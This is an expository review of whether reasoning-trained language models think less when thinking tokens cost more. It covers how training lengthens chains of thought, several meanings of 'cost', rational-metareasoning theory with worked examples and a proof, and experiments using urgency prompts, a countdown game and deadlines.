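# Whether reasoning-trained language models think less when thinking costs more

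## How a model comes to think at length, and what can make thinking costly

A reasoning-trained language model writes out its working before it gives an answer. In ordinary use, nobody fixes the length of that working in advance. The model may write thirty words for one question and ten thousand for the next, and whoever runs it pays for every word and waits longer when there are more of them. People who pay for advice by the minute tend to keep meetings short, and one might likewise expect a good reasoner to think less when thinking costs more. This is hard to test because researchers use the word "cost" for at least seven different arrangements, and a model can detect only some of them.

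### Tokens and chains of thought

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list. The list for the open-weight gpt-oss models has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At each step the model assigns a probability to every entry, and software draws one and adds it to the text the model uses for the next step. Each token takes another pass through the model, so the number of tokens is a fair measure of the computation behind an answer. Time is a worse measure because latency depends heavily on hardware, serving software and model size, as Zhu and Li (2025) point out in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*. They also note that the results reported for most methods of shortening a model's reasoning omit latency.

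The chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its final answer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, uses the term for the tokens a model produces when a prompt asks it to show its work. Thinking tokens are the tokens in the chain of thought, and their number is used to measure how much the model deliberates.

Instruction-tuned models have learned to follow requests but not to reason at length first. They can still write a chain of thought if the request calls for steps, but it is usually short. A reasoning-trained model has had further training, either by reinforcement learning or on the output of a model trained that way, and writes a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 models of 2024 were the first prominent examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares the two types on a simple maths problem.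 GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, followed one line of working to an answer without checking it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tried several approaches and kept checking its work as it went.

Thinking made outputs several times longer in tests with the toolkit *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026). Gemma-4-31B averaged 344 output tokens with thinking off and roughly 1,270 with it on, a 3.7-fold increase. Qwen-3.6-27B went from 372 to roughly 2,050, a 5.5-fold increase.

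Many recent models can run with thinking on or off using the same weights, which complicates the division into two types. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how software turns thinking off in Qwen3 by starting the reply with an empty thinking block, which the model has learned to follow with a direct answer. Comparing the two modes of one such model holds the weights fixed, unlike comparing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1.

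### How training on checkable answers lengthens the chain

The usual technique is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as training on tasks whose outcomes a program can check, such as math problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a detailed recipe. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of the model, training ran as follows.

1. The model receives a question with a known answer and writes 16 attempts at it. Sampling involves chance, so the attempts differ.
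2. A program scores each attempt. A correct final answer earns a reward, and so does putting the working and the answer inside the required tags. Nothing else counts.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt with its group, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and all 16 have the right format. Each right attempt then gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
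4. An update makes the tokens of the positive attempts more probable and those of the negative attempts less so. Training moves on to new questions and repeats this thousands of times.

The reward doesn't depend on length, so a correct answer gets the same reward after 800 tokens as after 8,000. But if attempts that backtrack and check their work are right more often, training reinforces checking, which makes responses longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average response grew steadily during training, while its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

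DeepSeek did limit length, stopping every attempt at 32,768 tokens. An attempt that reached the limit before stating an answer could not earn the reward for accuracy. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the company doubled the limit to 65,536, and both performance and response length jumped, which suggests that the old limit had been holding the model back. Below the limit, training did not penalize length, so nothing in it would teach a model to save tokens for its own sake.

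Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen answers. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), the answers of small instruction-tuned models became shorter early in training and stayed short, even as accuracy improved. Adding a reward for length made the answers longer but left accuracy about the same.

### Stopping and being stopped

A reasoning-trained model ends its chain of thought by producing a special closing token. At every step, the model assigns a probability to this token and to every other token in its vocabulary. *ThinkBrake* (2025) describes how close the model is to stopping as the margin between the closing token and the most likely other token. This margin should narrow as useful reasoning runs out, and the thinking ends once the closing token becomes the most likely. The model "chooses" how long to think only in the sense that its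 own output ends the thinking, and it need not have planned a length beforehand.

Some small models fail to stop reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never produced the closing marker on a non-trivial share of prompts. The models kept reasoning until they had filled their context window, the maximum text they can handle, and a limit of 32,000 tokens was needed to get usable scores.

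Being cut off is different from choosing to stop. If a model left alone would produce $\ell$ thinking tokens, and software enforces a limit of $B$ tokens without the model's knowledge, the experimenter records a length of $\min(\ell, B)$. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) provides a clear example. Each model wrote one thought of up to 2,048 tokens per question, without being shown a budget. The researchers then cut that same thought at 0, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens and recorded the answer the model favoured at each point. This is a sensible way to measure how much extra thinking helps, but it cannot measure a model's willingness to stop.

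*ESTAR* (2026) makes the same distinction, using one symbol for the full natural length and another for the point of a forced stop. When there is a limit, it also helps to know the completion rate, which *InftyThink+* (2026) defines as the share of attempts that the model finishes by itself within the limit. If this rate is well under 100%, the average length partly reflects the limit set in the software.

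### Seven things that go by the name of cost

In this report, a model can perceive a cost if the cost appears somewhere in the text that its next token depends on. Whether the cost ever affected the training reward is a separate question, and outsiders often can't answer it for closed models because the developers don't publish the full reward.

| Kind of cost | Can the model perceive it? | Did it affect the training reward? |
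|---|---|---|
| Price stated in the prompt | Yes, as text | Not in DeepSeek-R1's recipe |
| Deadline | The stated time, if the prompt gives it; not the passing seconds | Not in DeepSeek-R1's recipe |
| Requested token budget | The request; the running count only if someone supplies one | Only where developers trained for it |
| Hard cut-off | No, unless the prompt also mentions it | A limit during training did; a user's limit did not |
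| Effort setting | Usually, as words or a marker in the prompt | Yes in some models, such as DeepSeek-V4 |
| Budget shared with other problems | Yes, if the prompt explains it | Not where training scores each question alone |
| Length penalty in training | No | Yes, by definition |

Of the ways to make thinking costly, stating a price matches this report's question most closely. The price of thinking is what one more thinking token costs, in the same units as the reward for a right answer, so a proper statement of it gives both the cost per token and the reward. Looser versions are common. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) includes a prompt stating that longer thinking "costs more money and more time" and asking the model to pick the lowest effort level that will still solve the task. The prompt mentions a cost without giving a rate, and it also instructs the model to economise,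 so a low choice could be a response to either the cost or the instruction.

A model can read a deadline in its prompt, but it has no clock to track the time remaining. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, had models judge simulated laboratory samples with between 2.1 and 60 seconds to answer. In their deadline studies, the prompt included the cutoff, and a separate program replaced any late answer with the default action of rejecting the sample. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, observes that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a consumer one, and a model can't tell from the prompt which one it is running on. When he asked GPT-5 how long tasks would take it, the median estimate was about six times too high. According to *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), a model could in principle estimate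 elapsed time from the number of tokens it has written, if it knew its own speed.

A requested budget is a sentence such as "use at most 200 tokens". Here too, the model gets the target but doesn't automatically get a running count of the tokens it has used, though some developers supply one. *HRBench* (2026) reproduces a prompt for the model Seed-OSS in which the chain of thought includes notes on how many tokens have been used and how many remain. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documentation describes a countdown shown to its Claude models as they work, covering thinking, tool use and output together. Anthropic calls this budget advisory, and a separate setting controls truncation.

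A hard cut-off gives the model no warning. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a response that reaches the user's output limit comes back marked "incomplete", possibly before any visible answer, and OpenAI still charges for the reasoning tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a gentler form, in which software stops the thinking at the limit and inserts a phrase that moves the model on to its answer. The model receives this phrase only after its thinking has been stopped.

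Effort settings are mostly text inside the prompt. For gpt-oss, the setting is a phrase such as "Reasoning: low". The template for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, printed in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), contains a line giving effort as a number from 1 to 100. Training distinguishes these settings from an ordinary request. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained each effort mode with its own context window and its own length penalty, which reduces the training reward for longer output. In that model, a mode marker is therefore associated with a length that training rewarded, and the model can produce that length without weighing any cost as it answers.

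When several problems share one token budget, a model that spends a token on one problem gives up whatever that token would have earned on the others. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) studies this arrangement.

The cost most people have in mind is the user's bill, which is not one of these seven and is normally not included in the model's input. Providers charge for thinking tokens at the output rate and report the count to the customer's software afterwards. In a sample record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* documentation, 312 of 348 output tokens were used for thinking. If a provider doubled its prices, the model would receive the same text as before, so there would be no reason for its answers to change length. A user can mention the cost in the prompt. Anthropic suggests a line to the effect that thinking adds delay and is worth using only where it improves the answer, but the model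 is then responding to that sentence rather than to the cost itself.

### One sum, three costs

In an example with invented token counts, a model asked "What is 17 × 24?" uses 180 thinking tokens when nothing discourages long thinking. By token 60 it has computed 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and their sum, 408. It uses the other 120 tokens to check the answer.

When thinking has a price, the prompt offers 1 point for a right answer and charges 0.001 of a point per thinking token. If the answer is right either way, stopping at 60 tokens leaves 0.94 of a point and continuing to 180 leaves 0.82, so the checks cost 0.12. At a tenth of the price, they would cost 0.012. Whether the checks are worth making depends on how much they raise the chance of a right answer. Regardless, a model that makes them at the lower price and skips them at the higher one has responded to the price.

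If the prompt instead asks for at most 60 thinking tokens, the model may comply, and may write the same chain of thought, word for word, as it did under the high price. But the request doesn't penalize a sixty-first token, so complying shows only that the model can follow a request about length.

If thinking is cut off at 40 tokens and the prompt doesn't mention the limit, the text might break off just after "340 +". Recorded thinking then falls 78%, from 180 tokens to 40, even though the model was still on course to use 180. A model on course to use 5,000 would also be recorded at 40, so the shorter output is not evidence that either model chose to think less.

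### The question

Cost sensitivity is a change in thinking length caused by a change in the price of thinking, with the task, the reward and the token limit held fixed. For a task $x$, a reward $R$ for the right answer, a token limit $L$ and a price $c$ per thinking token, it is the difference

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x, R, L, c_{\text{high}}] - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x, R, L, c_{\text{low}}].$$

A negative value means that the model thinks less when thinking costs more, a positive value means that it thinks more, and zero means that the price makes no difference. The limit $L$ must be high enough that the model nearly always stops by itself; otherwise the recorded lengths are not values of $\ell$. The two prompts should differ only in price, because adding "be brief" to the higher-price prompt also tests whether the model follows instructions. A model that writes more on hard problems than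 on easy ones is responding to difficulty, which it could do without responding to price.

We don't yet know the sign or size of that difference in reasoning-trained models, whether only the newest of them show one, or how they compare with instruction-tuned models given the same prices.

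## What a cost-sensitive reasoner would do

More thinking is worthwhile only if the likely improvement in the answer outweighs the drawbacks of thinking longer. Artificial intelligence researchers expressed this idea mathematically decades before reasoning-trained models existed, for programs that had to act under time pressure. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) discusses a 75-year-old patient in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program can recommend a ventilator at once, or it can keep calculating the probability that her lungs are failing. An unnecessary ventilator may mean a long and risky hospital stay, but if her lungs are failing, delay raises the risk of cardiac arrest. The best time to stop calculating depends on how fast the estimate is improving and how fast the danger is growing.

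### The value of computation

The best-known version of the theory is rational metareasoning, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991. Metareasoning means deciding which steps of thought to take and when to stop. Its central quantity is the value of computation. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) define this as the expected improvement in a decision from taking a step and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of those steps. Stopping has a value of zero, so the reasoner should keep thinking until no step has a positive value.

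If the reasoner will act straight after a step $s$, the value of that step is

$$\text{VOC}(s,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b'] - \max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\right] - \text{cost}(s),$$

where $b$ is the reasoner's belief before the step, $b'$ its belief afterwards, and $U(a)$ the worth of action $a$. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, use a version of this equation as a training reward, with tokens as the steps and possible answers as the actions.

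Suppose a model has two candidate answers and gives the first a 60% chance of being right. A right answer earns 1 point, and checking deducts 0.01. If the check is equally likely to leave the model 90% or 30% sure of the first answer, the model will switch to the second answer in the 30% case, where the second has a 70% chance of being right. Its overall chance of being right rises to 80%, the average of 90% and 70%, so the check gains 0.19 points on average after the deduction. But if the check could only move its confidence to 65% or 55%, the model would give the first answer either way, and checking would lose it 0.01 points. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists two reasons not to compute: the gain is too small to justify the computation, or the computation can't make a difference.

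Judging each step as if it were the last is simpler than looking ahead, but it can stop a reasoner too soon. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations* that changing a decision often takes more than one computation. The opening lines of a proof may settle nothing and still be worth writing, because the value of a computation includes the later computations it makes possible (Oh and Gobet, 2025, *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*). In a prediction task that allowed up to 29 steps of evidence, Callaway and colleagues trained a policy that took account of later steps and scored 20.3% better on average than the one-step rule. The one-step rule is right when each step helps less than the one before, as in the example that follows.

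### A worked example

Suppose that after $t$ thinking tokens a model's chance of answering correctly is

$$p(t) = 0.9\left(1 - e^{-t/1000}\right).$$

This starts at zero, climbs quickly and levels off at 90%. A right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each token costs $c$ points, so the expected score is $p(t) - ct$. One more token raises the chance of a right answer by about $0.0009\,e^{-t/1000}$. The model should stop when that gain has fallen to $c$, which gives

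$$t^* = 1000 \ln\left(\frac{0.0009}{c}\right).$$

At a price of 0.0009 or more, even the first token isn't worth buying, and the best length is zero.

| Price per token | Best length | Chance of a right answer | Spent on thinking | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2,197 tokens | 80% | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 0.0003 | 1,099 tokens | 60% | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.0009 | 0 tokens | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When the price triples from 0.0001 to 0.0003, the best length of thinking halves, but total spending on thinking still rises. Higher spending is therefore not evidence that a model fails to respond to the price.

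If the model keeps writing 2,197 tokens at the tripled price, it is still right 80% of the time. But it now spends 0.66 of a point on thinking, so it earns 0.14 when it could have earned 0.27. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would rank this model above the cost-sensitive one, 80% to 60%.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work out when to stop on the same kind of curve under a constant cost of delay. In their example, the best stopping time is 9.16 seconds, and doubling the cost of delay reduces it by 76%, to 2.23 seconds. In the token example, doubling the price from 0.0001 to 0.0002 reduces the best length by only 32%, from 2,197 tokens to 1,504. The percentages differ because Horvitz and Breese's example starts closer to the price at which thinking stops being worthwhile. On this kind of curve, each doubling removes the same number of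 tokens (693 here), which is a larger share of a shorter chain of thought. Horvitz and Breese also solve an inverse-power curve, on which each doubling removes a fixed proportion instead. How much a model should shorten its thinking therefore depends on how its accuracy grows with length.

### When a habit is good enough

Working out the best length of reasoning for every question would itself take effort. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian observe that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem. They propose a standard called bounded optimality, which judges a whole program by how well it does across its environment compared with any other program the same machine could run.

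*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the same standard to people. A person is resource-rational when they use the mental strategy with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of the time and effort it takes. This is an opportunity cost, because effort spent on one decision can't be used for later ones. Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, development and learning have already found good rules for most decisions, so a person can usually follow a simple rule without doing this calculation on the spot.

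A language model's habits could likewise be well adapted to its training. DeepSeek-R1's reward did not depend on length, so long chains of thought may have suited the conditions in which it learned. But if the model thinks for just as long when a prompt triples the price of thinking, it is still insensitive to that price.

A reasoner gains little by adjusting to a small price change. If the price in the worked example rises by 10%, from 0.0001 to 0.00011, the best length falls by 95 tokens, but making the change gains only 0.0005 of a point. Spending more than about four tokens thinking about the price would cancel that gain. When the price triples, the adjustment gains 0.13 of a point, and it would take 432 tokens to cancel it. An experiment that raises the price by a tenth could therefore find no response even in a very good reasoner.

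### Why the best length cannot rise with the price

The worked example depends on a convenient formula, but the direction of the response does not. Let $U(t)$ be the expected reward after $t$ tokens, on a curve of any shape, including one on which too much thinking lowers accuracy. Let $t_1$ be the best length at price $c_1$, and $t_2$ the best length at a higher price $c_2$. Since each length is at least as good as the other at its own price,

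$$U(t_1) - c_1 t_1 \ge U(t_2) - c_1 t_2,$$

$$U(t_2) - c_2 t_2 \ge U(t_1) - c_2 t_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves

$$(c_2 - c_1)(t_1 - t_2) \ge 0.$$

The price difference is positive, so $t_2$ cannot be greater than $t_1$. Economists use a similar argument to show that a firm never uses more of an input because its price has gone up. This follows from a more general result that lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison call the Law of Supply.

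A real model's thinking varies in length from one attempt to the next, and a good stopping rule would depend on what the model had found so far. The proof still holds if $t$ is the average length under a stopping rule and $U$ is the average reward. Hay and colleagues also prove that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the gain from perfect information divided by the price of a computation. With 1 point for a right answer and a price of 0.0001 per token, a model that averages more than 10,000 tokens is thinking too long, whatever its accuracy curve looks like.

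Even a perfect cost-sensitive reasoner can exceed any limit on the length of a single attempt. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. The reasoner can simulate the uncertain option at a cost, and its belief about that option depends only on the difference between the number of successes and failures. A success followed by a failure returns the reasoner to its earlier belief, so if another simulation was worth the cost before, it still is. Long runs like this are rare but possible, so one very long chain of thought doesn't prove that a model ignored the cost of thinking.

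The proof also allows the best length to stay the same when the price changes. In the multiplication example, 17 × 24, the model had its answer by token 60. If it had no chance of being right before then and the later checks didn't improve its accuracy, 60 tokens would be the best length at every price below one-sixtieth of a point per token. A model that wrote 60 tokens at both a low and a high price in that range would be behaving optimally. Experimenters need tasks on which accuracy improves gradually with length, or they may mistake this behavior for insensitivity to price.

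### How thinking could still lengthen

The proof compares two situations that differ only in price, whereas a prompt that mentions a price may change other things as well.

The model may treat the price as a sign of how much the task matters. People tend to accept a higher price for thought when a decision is important, and a model trained on human writing might make the same association. Horvitz and colleagues include the stakes of a decision in its value, so higher stakes can justify more thinking. If the price in the worked example triples and the model infers that a right answer is worth 5 points instead of 1, its best length is 2,708 tokens, more than the 2,197 it wrote at the low price.

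An inference about difficulty has a less predictable effect. Suppose the price rises by 20%, to 0.00012, and the model concludes that the problem is harder and that accuracy will build up half as fast. Its best length then rises from 2,197 tokens to 2,644. If the price triples instead and the model draws the same conclusion, its best length is 811 tokens, below the 1,099 for the original problem at that price, because further tokens add too little accuracy to justify their price. The model is less likely to make either inference when the prompt states the reward and the problem's difficulty is plain from its content.

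A model may also think longer because it uses tokens to weigh the trade-off. Horvitz and Breese add a constant to their total for the time taken to work out when to halt. A model might write 200 tokens about whether further thought is worthwhile, and end up with a longer chain of thought than if nobody had mentioned a price. Comparing a high stated price with a low one largely removes this effect, since the model makes the same calculation in both cases, but comparing a stated price with no price does not remove it.

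Finally, thinking can save expensive actions later. When the only aim is to finish as soon as possible, Horvitz and Breese recommend planning until one more second of planning would save only one second of execution. Suppose a model is repairing a program and pays for every token it writes, including its commands. It can think for 100 tokens and then use 1,000 tokens to run every available test, with an 85% chance of success, or it can think for 600 tokens about which tests matter and use 300 to run those, with an 80% chance. If success is worth 1 and each token costs 0.0001, running every test has the higher expected net value, 0.74 against 0.71. At 0.0003 per token, thinking first is better, 0.53 against 0.52. The higher price raises the best amount of thinking from 100 tokens to 600, although total output falls from 1,100 to 900, as the proof requires. For tasks with tools, researchers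 therefore need to count total output as well as thinking tokens.

### Telling cost sensitivity from obedience

A model that writes less when the price is higher might be weighing costs, or it might be treating the price as a request to be brief. The theory gives two ways to tell these apart.

A cost-sensitive model should shorten its thinking most where further thought helps least. If accuracy builds up five times as fast on a second problem as on the one in the worked example, the best lengths at a price of 0.0001 are 761 tokens for the faster problem and 2,197 for the slower one. Removing the last 500 tokens would lower accuracy by 22 percentage points on the faster problem and by 6 on the slower one. If the price triples, the model should cut only 220 tokens from the faster problem but 1,099 from the slower one. A model that simply follows a request to be brief might halve both, which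 would look like the best response to the price if only the slower problem were tested. To tell these responses apart, an experimenter has to measure how accuracy grows with length on each problem, perhaps by cutting off finished chains of thought at several points, as S1Arena-MM did.

A model left to itself might take the price into account and still fail this test, because it predicts badly whether more thinking will help and so cuts the wrong tokens. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) separate the decision to stop into prediction and weighing. They trained a small network to read a model's internal states and predict, among other things, whether its current answer was right and whether it would reach a right answer later. A separate rule then weighed those predictions against a token price. When the price changed, only this rule had to change, because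 the price doesn't affect what further thinking is likely to achieve. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, this controller cut generated tokens by 41% for Qwen3-1.7B and 51% for OLMo-3-7B-Think without loss of accuracy. Both models had been generating many tokens they didn't need. Their internal states contained usable information about when to stop, but the added controller made that decision.

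The other test is to multiply the reward, the price and any penalty for a wrong answer by the same factor. If a right answer is worth $R$ points, the best length in the worked example becomes $1000\ln(0.0009R/c)$, which depends only on the ratio of reward to price. The best length is therefore the same for a reward of 3 points and a price of 0.0003 per token as for a reward of 1 point and a price of 0.0001.

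| Reward | Price per token | Cost-sensitive model | Model with a fixed habit | Model that reacts to the word "expensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 2,197 | 2,197 | 2,197 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 1,099 | 2,197 | 1,099 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 3,296 | 2,197 | 2,197 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 2,197 | 2,197 | 1,099 |

The last column assumes that the prompt describes thinking as expensive whenever the price is 0.0003, and that the model responds by halving its chain of thought. When the reward is 1, this model looks the same as a cost-sensitive one. When the reward is 3, the two differ because this model still thinks less, even though the higher reward offsets the higher price. The model with a fixed habit passes the scaling test because it never changes the length of its chain of thought, so the test is informative only for a model that also responds when the price alone changes.

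A fixed penalty provides another check. If the prompt imposes a 0.2-point penalty on each question, regardless of how long the model thinks, the expected score falls by 0.2 at every length and the best length doesn't change. A model that thinks less under these terms is reacting to the mention of a penalty, since using fewer tokens can't reduce it.

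## Experiments that state a price or add time pressure

The most direct experiment would vary only the price per thinking token stated in the prompt, and would test both reasoning-trained and instruction-tuned models that had not been trained to respond to such prices. A literature search in December 2026, mostly of preprints, found no such experiment. It also found no other test of how models without that training respond to a stated price, though such studies may exist.

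*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), which studies how far ahead models look when they play a game, describes language models as "known to be cost-insensitive". In one of the four works it cites for this, De Sabbata and colleagues trained models to use fewer tokens. If training can remove tokens without harm, the model was wasting them, but it may still have been sensitive to price. For example, a model might think for twice the best length at every price and still think less when the price triples.

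The same paper suggests that useless deliberation may persist because nothing penalises it. Human beginners plan shallowly in a new game, which gives them reasonable accuracy for little effort. The models wrote out deeper searches but chose their moves by shallow evaluation. An experiment could test the explanation by adding a penalty for deliberation and checking whether the useless part shrinks.

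### Points and pay

*e1* (2025), which trains models to adjust how much they reason, comes closest to stating a price. In one experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the prompt set the level of effort as a number of points from 1 to 5, and training penalised length. With a very small penalty, the model wrote less than the untrained baseline and got more answers right, but changing the number of points did not change how much it wrote. Length varied with the points only when training gave length more weight.

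So this model did not infer from the prompt alone that a different number of points called for a different amount of thought. A much larger model might, since it can calculate a trade-off when someone explains it. The e1 result doesn't show whether it would, because the model was small and its developers had trained it for the task.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) varies the reward instead. In some prompts, it offers money for each correct answer, though the model never receives any. In some, it tells the model to behave like a human participant. A neutral prompt serves as the control, and each model attempts each task 20 times.

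Offering a model a reward for correct answers without charging for tokens is a weak test of cost sensitivity. With no charge, the best reasoning length is the one that maximizes accuracy, however large the reward is. The size of the reward affects the best length only when tokens also have a price. A model that thinks longer for more pay may be acting as if tokens had an unstated price, or it may associate pay with effort because people do.

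### Urgent wording

More evidence exists on time pressure. The largest relevant experiment, in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, tested four instruction-tuned and two reasoning-trained models on 2,017 questions from OpenbookQA (common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (hard science). The normal prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and an answer. The urgent prompt added a sentence drawn at random from a pool, such as "I'm in a big hurry right now. Please give me the answer quickly!!!" Each model answered every question five times under each prompt.

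The table gives the change in tokens from the normal prompt to the urgent one. The counts cover the whole response, which for these prompts is mostly reasoning. The last column is a simple average of the three changes.

| Model | Type | Released | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | July 2024 | +0.9% | −8.9% | −1.7% | −3.2% |
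| Qwen-2.5-7B | Instruction-tuned | September 2024 | −8.4% | −4.9% | −7.8% | −7.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Instruction-tuned | September 2024 | −20.7% | −11.4% | −8.6% | −13.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instruction-tuned | December 2024 | −10.4% | −6.5% | −6.7% | −7.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Reasoning-trained | January 2025 | −12.9% | −5.0% | −0.8% | −6.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning-trained | March 2025 | −12.3% | −13.7% | −7.5% | −11.2% |

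Length fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons. (The paper reports a 0.7% rise in Llama-3.1-8B's tokens on GPQA, but the counts it lists fall from 2,900 to 2,851, or 1.7%. The accuracy and token changes seem to have been swapped.) The average fall was 5.1% for the two small models, 10.7% for the two large instruction-tuned ones and 8.7% for the two reasoning-trained ones. Reasoning training therefore made no obvious difference to how much length fell.

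The model family may matter more than reasoning training. Llama-3.1-8B shortened its output less than Qwen-2.5-7B did, Llama-3.3-70B less than Qwen-2.5-72B, and the reasoning-trained model built on Llama less than the Qwen team's QwQ. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to attribute the differences to reasoning training.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 33.8% on GPQA under the normal prompt, oddly far below the 49.0% of Llama-3.3-70B, the model it was built from. Unfinished answers could cause this gap. If many answers hit a token limit under both prompts, their recorded length could hardly fall, which might explain the change of only 0.8%.

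The paper interprets the shorter responses as "temporal empathy", meaning that models recognise a user's lack of time and adapt to it. Its first experiment gives this some support, since the models evidently associate more text with more time. When they were shown two replies and asked which had taken longer to write, they chose correctly between 67% and 92% of the time without hints, mostly by comparing length.

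But the urgent prompt contains no price. It includes an explicit request for a quick answer but no description of what the user would lose by waiting. A model could treat "quickly" as another word for "briefly", a connection the paper discusses. The experiment also used only one level of urgency, so it compares a prompt that mentions time with one that doesn't. Any effect of the extra sentence, including its tone and exclamation marks, would appear as an effect of urgency.

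The accuracy results don't help distinguish the two explanations. Accuracy stayed within about 1% of its normal level on the two easier sets. On GPQA, scores rose for all six models, and QwQ improved from 59.5% to 62.4% while writing 515 fewer tokens. The removed tokens apparently weren't helping, so cutting them would make sense even if tokens were free. The models did not have to give up any accuracy to save tokens.

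The paper offers one argument that the models do more than obey the prompt. The average fall was 10.6% on OpenbookQA, 8.4% on GSM8K and 5.5% on GPQA, which the paper interprets as a sign that models balance brevity against difficulty. That is possible, but a cost-sensitive model wouldn't necessarily produce this pattern. When the price triples in the previous section's example, the best length falls by 29% on the problem where accuracy builds up quickly and by 50% on the slower one. The pattern also reverses when the cuts are measured in tokens instead of percentages. QwQ cut 98 tokens per question on OpenbookQA, 104 on GSM8K and 515 on GPQA. A simpler explanation is that one sentence in the prompt has less influence after 5,000 tokens of reasoning about a science question than after 200 tokens about a common-sense one.

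*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) raises a stronger objection to using time pressure in experiments. Psychologists who make people wait before answering give them a chance to suppress their immediate reaction, but a sentence about time doesn't change how much time a language model has. According to the paper, only changing the computation a model uses can give it more or less time, so the third study removes the sentence and varies the effort setting of reasoning models instead.

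This claim is right about the clock but overstated about length. In the urgency experiment, a sentence alone changed how much models wrote, because a model's own output determines when it stops. The paper's precaution is still good, and a price experiment needs to reverse it by keeping the effort setting fixed and changing only the stated price.

### A countdown that runs on tokens

The same researchers also built BombRush, a game in which the model searches an 8-by-8 grid for a bomb before it explodes. At every step, the model receives a map, a signal giving the bomb's distance and direction, and the number of seconds left. It replies with a move and its reasoning. The reasoning uses up time at a fixed rate (500 tokens take 5 seconds in the paper's example), so a long explanation of one move leaves less time for the others.

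Four models played 100 games in each of three versions. The small models could not navigate well enough to take part. In a version with treasure in place of the bomb and no time limit, tokens per step stayed steady. With the bomb, Llama-3.3-70B and especially QwQ-32B wrote less as the time ran down. Qwen-2.5-72B, which was concise from the start, barely changed. The distilled DeepSeek model wrote much less after its first step in every version, with larger drops when there was a time limit. In the hardest version, the bomb also moved, and the model had to give up a move each time to locate it.

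This experiment is better evidence than the urgency experiment because a wordy model actually loses time. Both an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning-trained model adapted, so either type can adapt.

But the average number of tokens per step could fall even if the model never adapts. Suppose it uses 300 tokens per step in half of its games and 1,000 in the other half. With a 60-second countdown at 100 tokens per second, the wordy games end after six steps and the concise ones can last for twenty. The average would be 650 tokens for the first six steps and 300 after that, even though usage stayed constant within each game. The treasure version has no explosion to remove the wordy games, so its average would stay flat. Such selection could account for some of the reported decline, and comparing early and late steps within the same game would show how much.

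BombRush also doesn't vary the price. Every token takes the same fraction of a second, and only the time left changes. An experimenter could turn it into a price test by running the same maps at two rates, say 5 and 15 seconds per 500 tokens, with enough time on the clock that the higher rate doesn't end most games early.

### Deadlines in seconds

Unlike a price, a hard deadline adds no penalty for each token used before it, but it makes a late answer worthless. A model that normally takes 5 seconds therefore has no reason to think less under a limit of 10 or 60 seconds. Only a limit near or below its usual time should make it think less.

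In the main deadline experiments of the November 2026 study by Barazandeh and colleagues, the prompt gave such limits only indirectly. The prompt was a block of structured data with a field for the cutoff. In one example, the evidence became available at 5 seconds, the cutoff was at 17.1 seconds, and removing the sample would take 10 seconds. The model had to subtract to work out that it had 2.1 seconds to answer.

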